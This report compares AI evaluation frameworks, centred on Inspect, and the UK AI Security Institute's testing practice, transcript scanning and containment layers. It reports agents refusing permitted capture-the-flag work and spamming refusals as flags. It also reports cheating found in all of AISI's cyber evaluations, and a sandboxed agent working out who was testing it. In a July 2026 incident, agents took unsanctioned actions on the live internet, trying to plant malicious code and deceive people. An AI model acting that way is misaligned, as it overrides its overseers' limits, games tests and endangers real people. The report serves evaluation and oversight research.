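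AISI found a larger problem of this kind in its 6,390 capture-the-flag attempts. According to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, about 30% of the transcripts from one model, B4, were unusually long, at around 800 messages. In these transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model typically submitted this text as a flag, calling the submission tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The pass rate counted these refusals as failed attempts, although the model hadn't tried to find the flag. AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 could solve those tasks.

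Transcripts can also reveal clues that the evaluator gave the model by accident. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from AgentHarm, a test of harmful agent behaviour. Researchers only noticed later that its error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark", from which the model could infer that it was being tested.

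### What the other harnesses keep

In 2022, about a year before Inspect's code repository existed, visitors to HELM's public website could read the individual prompts and replies behind the scores. HELM still goes further than Inspect in publishing these records, since publication was part of the HELM project, whereas each evaluator using Inspect decides whether to publish. AISI's own capture-the-flag study used private tasks and anonymised the models, so outsiders can't check most of its transcripts.

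In lm-eval, command-line users add `--log_samples` and an output path to save each input and output, as *EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness* (2025) explains. Runs started from Python log samples by default, according to EleutherAI's *Python API*. A command-line user who omits the option may have only the aggregate scores, and then can't check for extraction errors or rescore the answers.

For local models, lm-eval also keeps a good record of each run's conditions. According to EleutherAI's *Entry Points*, it records the code revision, model arguments, random seeds, software environment and details of the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

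OpenAI Evals writes a file with one event per line, such as a model call or a comparison with the expected answer. Each event includes its sample's ID, so a program can group the events by question. A long conversation is harder to read in this file than in a viewer.

The four harnesses don't share a log format, but several other tools use Inspect's logs or its viewer. The R package vitals displays its own logs in a bundled copy of Inspect's viewer, according to tidyverse's *vitals_view*. Transluce provides a converter from `.eval` files to the format of Docent, its tool for exploring agent transcripts. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* reads Inspect logs as well as records from Claude Code and several monitoring services, such as LangSmith and MLflow. It has no ready-made import for lm-eval, HELM or OpenAI Evals, so a user would have to write one. Converting a log can't add information that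 the original program didn't record.

### When there is too much to read

If AISI's 6,390 transcripts averaged 10,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 4,260 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. Many transcripts were longer than 10,000 words. Reading a sample is useful, but it can miss rare problems and gives only a rough idea of how common the others are.

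Scout runs programs called scanners over the whole collection of transcripts. Some scanners simply search for words, while others have a language model read each transcript and label it. Dubois and colleagues used both kinds on transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. The scores were surprisingly low, and in some transcripts the agent had declined steps it called "too dangerous". A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed those that were worded differently.

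They therefore had a model read each transcript in full, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. The model labelled each transcript as no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal or critical refusal. In early trials, the model sometimes carried on with the security task instead of labelling it, so they made the instructions clearer.

Dubois and colleagues recommend having the scanner cite the relevant passage and checking its labels against human ones. The check should include transcripts that the scanner didn't flag, to estimate how many cases it missed. False alarms also matter, especially when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain a refusal, and a scanner finds 18 of them but also flags 5% of the rest. Only 27% of the 67 transcripts it flags would contain a refusal.

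### Transect and a run of 13 million tokens

Scout can find particular behaviours, but a reviewer may also want to know how a long run developed. AISI released Transect, an open-source package built on Scout, for this purpose in October 2026 (Pilditch, Voudouris et al., *Transect*, 2026). The evaluator first defines activities, such as "debugging" or "writing up", for a type of test. Transect then puts the agent's outputs on a timeline, uses a model to label them by activity, and adds recorded facts such as token use and messages from the human operator. Each label links to the original text.

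For their demonstration, Pilditch and colleagues used a single run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 was asked to do machine-learning research. Its brief, based on an unpublished paper by human researchers, was to develop a way to detect when changes in data would make a model less accurate, and to write its own paper. The agent ran in OpenClaw, whose transcripts Transect can also read. It started sub-agents 79 times, and the run generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them from the sub-agents.

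The timeline begins with a long period of setting up tools and permissions, often with the operator's help. Later, the agent moved between building and testing its method, and at the end it mostly wrote and reviewed the paper. Reviewing and writing used 10.7 million of the 14.5 million tokens that Transect assigned to activities, or about 74%. The paper doesn't explain why the 14.5 million total is higher than the 13 million it gives elsewhere. Developing ideas for a solution used about 22,000 tokens, or 0.15%, and only two of the main agent's 580 outputs received the label "hypothesising".

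The references in the run's final paper were also a possible concern. Pilditch and colleagues looked up all 46 in three public registries and couldn't confirm 18, compared with 4 of the 69 in the human paper. Somebody would have to check all 18, because a missing entry doesn't prove that the agent invented the reference.

The activity labels are less certain than the token counts and references. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled every output five times and gave 81.7% of them the same research-activity label each time. Pilditch and colleagues stress that this consistency doesn't show the labels are correct, since they had no human labels for comparison. Claude Opus 4.7 was also the model under test, and Dubois and colleagues warn that graders sometimes favour their own outputs. Asking the same model five times can't remove a bias it has every time. Transect can use several models as judges, which would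 have been a better choice here.

Each output also received only one main label, so a hypothesis in the middle of a debugging message could go uncounted. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that the agent didn't do that activity. The labels for sub-agents describe the work the main agent assigned them, which may differ from the work they did. The token shares also depend on the labels, because Transect counts tokens exactly but needs a label to assign them to an activity.

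The finding about ideas is still plausible, because the researchers who ran the original evaluation also noticed that the agents produced thorough negative results rather than new ideas. But we can't tell from one run whether this is a general pattern, or whether the model, the instructions or the agent software caused it.

### What a log can't bring back

A complete log lets another team check how the evaluators arrived at a score, but the team may not be able to repeat the run. If the model's provider has withdrawn it, the exported settings are not enough to run the evaluation again. A website may also have changed since the agent visited it. The log can keep the text that a tool originally returned, but an agent that searches again may find a corrected article.

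A log may be missing some of the model's reasoning, because providers can hide it or return only a summary. One model in AISI's capture-the-flag study also wrote no commentary in more than 75% of its messages. When both are missing, a reader can see every command but has to guess why the model chose it. Pilditch and colleagues mention that unrecorded reasoning might explain why they found so little scientific work in their transcript.

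## Which design choices suited government testing

Inspect's code repository dates from November 2023, the month the UK government launched AISI. The institute was planning its first tests while Allaire designed the framework, and its documents from that period show roughly what the software had to do.

### What AISI needed

*AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, which AISI published in February 2024, three months before Inspect's release, lists four subjects for testing: misuse in chemistry, biology and hacking; effects on people and society; models that act autonomously; and the strength of safeguards. AISI had about two dozen researchers and couldn't test every new model, so it picked those it thought most likely to have harmful capabilities. It isn't a regulator, and companies make their own release decisions. AISI publishes only some of its results and keeps the details of its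 methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests.

By October 2024, AISI had tested several models before release, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the working conditions. The models come from competing companies, so AISI gives each company and each pre-release test a code name and restricts information to the staff who need it. It wants access to the version the company plans to release and to a "helpful only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to switch safeguards on and off and to train the model further.

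AISI has little time to test each model. A round of automated tests takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If the results are worrying or surprising, AISI spends another week or two on manual work, such as improving elicitation and developing new attacks on the safeguards. In the most serious cases, experts examine the model for several weeks.

Some tests are open-ended questions, which a grader model marks using a subject expert's rubric. Others are agent tasks, often capture-the-flag challenges. AISI then reports to the company, which needs enough detail to trust the findings and fix the problems. But AISI doesn't want to reveal its full method, and in 2024 it was still working out with companies how much to share.

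### How the design met those needs

The last column of this table separates uses that AISI has documented from those that are only likely:

| Need | Inspect's design choice | Earlier harnesses in May 2024 | Evidence of use at AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models from several companies, some unreleased | One chat format for all providers, with extensions for private services | HELM and OpenAI Evals could connect to such models; lm-eval could use only their written answers | AISI tests models before release and writes its tests in Inspect; the use of private extensions is an inference |
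| Tests that require tools | Agents as solvers, with commands in a sandbox | OpenAI Evals needed a custom loop and sandbox; HELM and lm-eval had no agent loop | Documented in May 2024 |
| Confidential tests | Tests in separate packages, logs on the evaluator's own machines | All three could run private tests | Inference |
| New tests at short notice | Reusable solvers and scorers | OpenAI Evals was simpler for plain questions; none had ready-made agents | AISI's internal package of jailbreaks; otherwise an inference |
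| Results that others can examine | Full transcripts and a viewer | HELM published its prompts and replies; the other two could save theirs | Other governments have adopted Inspect; any exchange of logs is an inference |

Inspect's clearest advantage was in tests where models used tools. In its May 2024 update, AISI (2024) reported capture-the-flag results for models that could use a Python interpreter, a Bash shell and file-editing tools. The best models solved more than half of the picoCTF challenges, which are for high-school students. For harder challenges, AISI gave the models the kind of dedicated software that human players use. The update links to Inspect's documentation.

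AISI would have had to build the agent loop and the sandbox itself if it had used any of the earlier harnesses. In the case of OpenAI Evals, it would also have been adding them to a project that OpenAI controlled. AISI considers independence from the companies it tests a large part of the value of its tests, so relying on one of their harnesses would have been awkward. AISI never gave this as a reason for building Inspect, but it may well have influenced the decision.

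For closed models, Inspect's advantage over HELM's common interface was small in 2024 and lay mainly in tool calls and long conversations. Inspect also treats a "helpful only" model as another model name, so an evaluator can run the same task on it and on the release version. Suppose the release version scores 10% on a set of dangerous questions and the "helpful only" version scores 60%. The model evidently knows many of the answers, and the release version's low score comes largely from refusals. An evaluator who tested only the release version could mistake those refusals for ignorance.

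No harness can get an evaluator access to a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to demand access and relies on the companies' goodwill. This became a practical problem in September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review, and AISI wrote that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October, the UK's AI minister said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

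Confidentiality is a weaker argument for Inspect. AISI can publish the framework and keep its tests in private packages, but a team could also keep an lm-eval YAML file or a HELM scenario private. Using closed models is a greater risk to confidentiality, because every question goes to the company's servers. AISI therefore wants companies to guarantee that they won't log its tests.

Model grading can reveal even more, since the grader receives the expected answer along with the question. Inspect uses the tested model as the grader by default, so the company being tested gets both. An open model on the evaluator's own hardware is the safest grader for secret questions, provided it grades well enough.

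AISI saves time mainly through preparation. Before it connects a new model, it designs and reviews the experiments and drafts the report, a practice it calls preregistration. The plan covers the tasks, the scoring, the analysis and the rules for elicitation, but leaves the final prompts and settings open because they depend on the model. Inspect suits this approach well because the evaluator can adjust the solver during the testing period without changing the rest of the task. In HELM, each adjustment would mean editing the run specification.

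AISI also keeps the tasks it uses to improve prompts separate from those in the final test. Inspect doesn't enforce this separation, so the evaluator has to divide the dataset.

Inspect is less obviously the best choice for specialists who don't program. A chemist would find OpenAI's file of questions and answers easier to write than a Python task. In Inspect, the chemist can write the questions and the rubric while an engineer writes the function that turns them into samples. AISI probably divides the work this way, since its domain experts write the rubrics, but a new test then needs an engineer's time as well.

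Full transcripts are most useful inside the institute. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A table of scores wouldn't show this. Sharing transcripts with a company is harder because they contain the questions, targets and elicitation methods that AISI wants to protect, so AISI would have to remove much of the content or send a summary. AISI can give the test package to a partner government that also uses Inspect, which can then run it on its own computers. This avoids sending transcripts but requires a good deal of trust.

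### Evaluations in 2026 and joint tests

In 2026, AISI used Inspect for a study of token budgets by McFadyen and colleagues, which allowed up to 30 million tokens per run. AISI has since run much longer tests, although public accounts of them don't always name the framework.

In December 2026, for instance, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it built with the US security firm SpecterOps. The models started without login details and had to gain control of the company's research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives these results:

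| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved | Not given | Not given |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. AISI says it writes its tests in Inspect, so it probably ran this one there, but the article doesn't mention a framework.

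"Every completed run" excludes any runs that crashed, and the article doesn't give their number. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no human defenders. A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. A framework can run a misconfigured test exactly as written and still produce a misleading result, because it can't detect that the setup differs from what the author intended.

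AISI has also tested models jointly with other governments. It lists pre-deployment tests with its US counterpart of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 that December. A joint exercise in July 2025 tested agents on fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. In July 2026, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed US models on cyber capability.

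AISI's summaries don't name the software used in any of these tests. CAISI has adopted AISI's sandbox packages, so the two institutes may have used Inspect for Kimi K3, but this is a guess. The joint tests show that governments can agree on a common exercise, but they aren't evidence that Inspect made this possible.

### What Inspect leaves to other systems

In June 2026, the AI Security Institute released its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the systems around its evaluations. The Playbook has five layers:

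- Evaluate is the testing framework.
- Isolate covers containment, which should match the risk of the work.
- Connect handles calls to model providers, with records for auditing and control over costs.
- Run provides the researcher's machine, data and computing power.
- Scale hosts the largest open models on supercomputers.

Suppose a researcher wants to test a very large open model on a hacking task, with a closed model as the grader. Inspect defines the task, runs the agent's loop and records the score, while Scale hosts the open model. Isolate supplies the machines that the agent will attack and keeps them apart from the institute's network. Requests to the grader go through Connect, so the institute knows who made them and what they cost. The researcher does all this from a machine that belongs to Run.

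Inspect covers most of Evaluate and, with its sandbox packages, a good part of Isolate. Its common format for providers overlaps a little with Connect, but the format makes a request work with any company's model, while Connect lets the organisation supervise the requests. A separate record of the requests is also a useful check on the log files, which an evaluator can edit.

Some of AISI's engineering work in 2026 concerned weaknesses outside the framework. AISI reported that in an April experiment on its research platform, a sandboxed agent identified the institute by name and worked out some of its research activities, despite initial countermeasures. The sandbox kept the agent away from other systems but still contained information about AISI. In July, AISI's engineers used frontier models to search the research platform for configuration mistakes.

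A team that installs Inspect therefore gets only part of what AISI has. AISI spent two years building the whole stack, and it notes that most teams develop this infrastructure from scratch and rarely document it. METR calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations but still had to build a cloud platform on top of it. A new government institute that plans to test dangerous agents needs most of these layers, though a small group with a few question sets doesn't.

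### Apollo's reasons for and against

Apollo Research's three-month trial is one of the more informative outside judgements of Inspect, because Apollo already had its own working framework and had run tens of thousands of samples with it. Apollo hoped to share tests more easily, as converting them to its partners' frameworks had been painful. It also thought safety organisations should solve common problems such as secure sandboxes together.

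Apart from the lack of type safety, Apollo's objections would apply to almost any move from internal software to a shared project. Apollo would have less control over the design and have to wait for other people to add features. A general framework might also be harder to debug than a small one Apollo had built for itself. Moving the existing tests could take weeks and introduce new bugs.

During the trial, Apollo ran into problems but considered none fundamental. It found the design flexible enough for its current and future tests, and liked some features its own framework lacked, such as web browsing and tool approval. Apollo was also impressed by the developers, who often answered complex questions within minutes or hours and added many features the morning after Apollo asked for them.

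The Playbook announcement gives a slightly misleading account of this decision. Apollo's own post describes secure sandboxes and interpretability tools (software for studying a model's internal workings), which would take months to build, as examples of features it expected Inspect to add. This is therefore better evidence of Apollo's confidence in the developers than of the quality of the sandboxes at that time, so the sandboxes are a less certain reason for Apollo's switch.

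Apollo's post doesn't compare Inspect with lm-eval, HELM or OpenAI Evals, so its decision can't show that Inspect was better than any of them. Apollo also had some connection to AISI, having prepared a demonstration for it to show at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and wrote that their needs overlapped. The trial is good evidence that Inspect works for organisations that test frontier agents, but a university group comparing small open models would learn little from it.

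### The incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber evaluation. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the evaluation compared two simulated networks by running seven models on them, with 122 runs in total. In 10 of these runs, agents went beyond their task and took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

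In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and tried to deceive people in the process. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that it had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models would behave this way elsewhere, because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused material it had left online.

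No agent broke out of its sandbox. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' cyber filters, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The report gives several causes, which lie in different parts of the system:

| Cause | Where it lies | AISI's planned change |
|---|---|---|
| In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution | Test design | Check that each task is correct and solvable by the intended route |
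| The agents had no instruction to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people | Test design | Assume that an agent may exceed its task, and limit in advance what it can do |
| Internet access was open | Test design and infrastructure | Finer network controls, with a justification for any internet access |
| Only general security monitoring was in place | Infrastructure | Monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run |

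The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

AISI doesn't name its evaluation framework or blame it. Any harness that ran the same agents with the same internet access would have carried much the same risk. The risk wouldn't have arisen with HELM or lm-eval, but only because their standard designs couldn't run the test.

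Inspect leaves most safety decisions to the evaluator, including network access and the approval of tool calls. If AISI used Inspect here, an approver might have stopped some of the actions, though it could have missed commands that looked harmless. For high-risk tests, an institute could require network limits and monitoring outside the task file, so that a task author's mistake can't remove them.

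After the incident, AISI reviewed all 122 runs using automated transcript scanning and manual analysis, and found actions beyond the one that had triggered the alert. The transcripts helped because scores alone would have given AISI far less to search.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its evaluations and their environments. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work. AISI said it could now resume most of its evaluations, but described the changes as a first phase. This is AISI's account of its own systems. It had also said it intended to work with METR on an independent review.

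Tighter controls can make a test less realistic. AISI had given agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. Evaluators can put the expected tools in the sandbox beforehand, but an agent may fail because it needs one that isn't there. Evaluators should therefore report what the agent could access when they publish a score, especially if readers might compare that score with results from before October.

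### Comparability and simpler tests

The freedom that helps AISI look for a model's best performance also makes it harder for governments to compare results. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that safety institutes around the world use different assessments, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the lack of standardisation between the UK and US institutes.

Shared software wouldn't solve this problem by itself. Suppose two institutes use Inspect to test the same model on the same 100 challenges. One allows web search and 10 million tokens per challenge, and the model scores 45%. The other allows no search and 2 million tokens per challenge, and the model scores 30%. Both results can be correct, but a minister who sees only the two percentages might think one institute had made a mistake or the model had changed.

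HELM's uniform conditions would avoid much of this confusion. Institutes could set the same conditions in Inspect, but they would first have to agree on them, which may be hard. AISI lists as an open question how much effort to put into elicitation for each model, and how this affects comparisons between systems. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which several governments work on testing methods, was still discussing best practice at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026.

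Some government tests don't need Inspect's flexibility. An institute that wants to track open models on established multiple-choice benchmarks could use lm-eval, which has the tasks ready and can compare log-probabilities. The institute's staff would have less code to write and review. They would need a second tool when they started testing agents, but Shanghai AI Lab's use of both OpenCompass and Inspect suggests running two tools is manageable.

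AISI's early work included a test of this simpler kind. For the 2023 AI Safety Summit, AISI compared models released between 2021 and 2023 on 101 microbiology questions and reported that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60%. With 101 questions, the standard error at 60% is about five points, so the improvement was far too large to be due to chance. The summit was before Inspect's repository existed, and any of the three older harnesses could have put those questions to a model and collected the answers.
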